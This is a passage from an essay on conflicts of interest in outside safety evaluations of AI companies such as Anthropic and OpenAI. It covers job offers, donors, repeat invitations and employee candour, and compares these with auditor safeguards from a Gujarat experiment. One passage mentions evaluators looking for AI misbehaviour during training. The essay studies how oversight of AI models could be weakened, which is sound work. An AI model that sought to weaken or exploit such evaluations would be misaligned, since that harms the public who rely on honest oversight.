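These conditions deal directly with the outside stake. The earlier calculations showed that an accuracy bonus would have to be enormous to outweigh even a $10,000 gain from a convenient answer, so it is much cheaper to remove the gain. A ban on contingent payment keeps fees from depending on the answer, and secure funding relieves an evaluator's fear of having to lay off staff after a critical report.

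The signatories would allow redactions for a limited time, to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic had a broader right for METR's assessment, since it could redact any non-public information. The letter also calls for evaluators to have candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff and the same access as highly privileged employees. Transluce says its access to OpenAI isn't comparable to an employee's.

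The Forum has also published a standard, AEF-1, with a checklist where evaluators report the conditions they worked under. For example, they disclose whether the company had any organisational or financial control over them, and whether anyone working on the evaluation also worked for the company or its direct competitors. METR used the checklist in its Frontier Risk Report, and Transluce will use it at OpenAI. The checklist lets readers compare evaluations, but it relies on evaluators to describe their own conflicts of interest.

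### Job offers, donors and the next invitation

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard misses several obvious conflicts of interest. The employment question covers only employment at the time of the evaluation, so someone who left the company last month, or who has an offer to join it next month, can truthfully answer no.

One person who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The answer to the checklist question about simultaneous employment was still "No". METR disclosed the talks in its report so readers could take them into account, but disclosure doesn't remove an evaluator's interest in getting the job. Suppose the new job would raise an evaluator's salary from $200,000 to $800,000, and a harsh finding would make an offer ten percentage points less likely. The finding would then cost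 the evaluator $60,000 a year in expected pay.

Other fields have simple rules for conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman notes that the journal PNAS treats competing interests as relevant for 48 months, and that two American heart associations let experts with certain conflicts join a discussion but not vote on the recommendation. An evaluator could similarly let someone who is discussing a job with an AI company analyse data but leave the conclusions to others. The cooling-off periods in OpenAI's protocols might also help, depending on whom they cover and how long they last.

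AEF-1 rules out control of an evaluator by the company under evaluation, but it also doesn't expressly rule out control by that company's rivals. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the shares, Goodfire would have to disclose this under the standard but could continue assessing OpenAI. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but Goodfire could still have an investor that gains from bad news about OpenAI and a possible buyer that gains from good news.

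Donors influence evaluators less directly. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, an earlier essay by Bak-Coleman (2026), describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that support evaluators, and staff who move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks whether people would trust an oil-industry watchdog with similar links to BP and Shell. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs.

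It's hard to predict which way such donors would push a report. Someone who owns shares in an AI company gains from reassuring findings, but many of these donors give money because they worry that AI could be catastrophic, and they may be more impressed by alarming findings. METR's disagreements with Anthropic are therefore better evidence that it doesn't defer to Anthropic than that it isn't trying to please worried donors. The two pressures might partly cancel out, but nobody has measured either.

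People involved in the Forum responded to the first essay by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, which became the subject of the second. METR's own conflict policy goes further than the employment question. Staff must imagine publishing every potential conflict in full and consider whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less. Because this test doesn't depend on a list, it covers job talks, family ties and donors. But staff have to guess what an outsider would think, and people are poor judges of their own bias. In the experiments on advisers to buyers and sellers, the advisers recognised only a fraction of the effect their role had on them.

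The hardest conflict of interest to remove is an evaluator's hope of being invited back. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't address the use of future access to influence current evaluations. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI shows how this influence could work. The two intend to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's consent for the second, which could put pressure on Transluce even if OpenAI makes no threat.

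A company could reduce its power over an evaluator by agreeing to several assessments at once, so that the second doesn't depend on what the evaluator reports in the first. Publicity may also help, because OpenAI would look bad if it dropped an evaluator straight after a critical report. But it could still offer less access next time and cite security, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether that was the real reason or retaliation.

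### Employees who talk to evaluators

Evaluators also depend on employees being candid with them. Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and can request official statements about things they learn informally.

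Under these rules, an employee who isn't on the list can't easily tell Apollo in private that the official risk estimate is too low. Suppose the company's estimate is 5% and the employee believes 30%. The employee gains little by speaking up, because the benefits of a safer decision go mostly to other people, but the employee alone bears any damage to their career. Some will speak up anyway because staying silent feels dishonest, but the rules deter those who would be candid only if their employer didn't know.

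OpenAI's policy on raising concerns prohibits retaliation against employees who raise issues, provides a line for anonymous reports, and recognises employees' right to make disclosures to government agencies, including the Attorney General of California. METR and Apollo aren't government agencies, so that right doesn't cover an employee who shows them confidential test results. The company may see this as leaking trade secrets, whatever the employee's motive.

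California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to protect whistleblowers (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). These protections work best against obvious punishments such as dismissal. They help less when an employee gets duller projects or misses a promotion a year later, because the employee would have to show that the disclosure was the reason.

### Comparison with the Gujarat safeguards

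In Gujarat, a package of four changes cut auditors' false passes by about 80%. Nobody appears to have tested any of them on AI evaluators, so how well they would work there is a matter of inference. The table compares them with the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026:

| Gujarat safeguard | Practice at Anthropic and OpenAI | Plans and proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | Companies choose their evaluators, and OpenAI approves Transluce's individual staff | Not among the Forum's conditions |
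| Flat payment from a central fund | METR took no fee for its Anthropic assessment, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI | The Forum wants secure funding, but hasn't called for a common fund |
| Back-checks of a random sample | Evaluators check some company claims, but no second evaluator routinely checks the first | The Forum wants several evaluators who report how their conclusions differ; Illinois will require annual audits from 2028 |
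| Pay for accuracy | None where evaluators take no fee | Not among the Forum's conditions |

Unpaid evaluators don't lose income if a company stops working with them, as auditors in Gujarat did when factories stopped hiring them, a problem that central payment solved. But a company can still reward an evaluator with access. Random assignment is therefore more important, because an evaluator that can't affect its chance of being chosen again has less reason to please the company. A public body could keep a list of qualified evaluators and pick one at random for each assessment. However, few organisations have the necessary skills, and a company would have to give people it hadn't chosen access to its most sensitive systems.

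Back-checks would be easier to start. Apollo and METR will both look for misbehaviour during training at OpenAI, so each could repeat a random fifth of the other's tests without access to an entirely new part of the company. They would need OpenAI's permission to share evidence. They would also have to choose the sample after the first team had finished, because auditors who know in advance which tests the other team will repeat can be careful with only those.

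*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. These audits may be less reliable than that suggests, because requiring an audit doesn't by itself make the auditor honest. Gujarat's factories had been required to have audits for years before the experiment, and their auditors still weren't honest. Much will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors in Illinois, and on whether anyone repeats their work.

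Pay for accuracy might conflict with the Forum's conditions. In Gujarat, auditors' accuracy pay depended on their readings. Taken literally, the Forum's ban on rewards "contingent on the evaluator's findings" would forbid this, although the signatories presumably meant payment for favourable findings. A standard could ban rewards for a particular answer but allow rewards for accuracy.

Evaluators would also need to report something that outsiders can score. Outsiders can't score METR's descriptions of a risk as "low" or a threshold crossing as "plausible". An evaluator could instead state the probability that a company will report a critical safety incident within a year. SB 53 requires large developers to report these incidents within 15 days. The company would still decide which incidents to report, so an evaluator who expected it to hide some would have to give a probability lower than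 the real risk of an incident.
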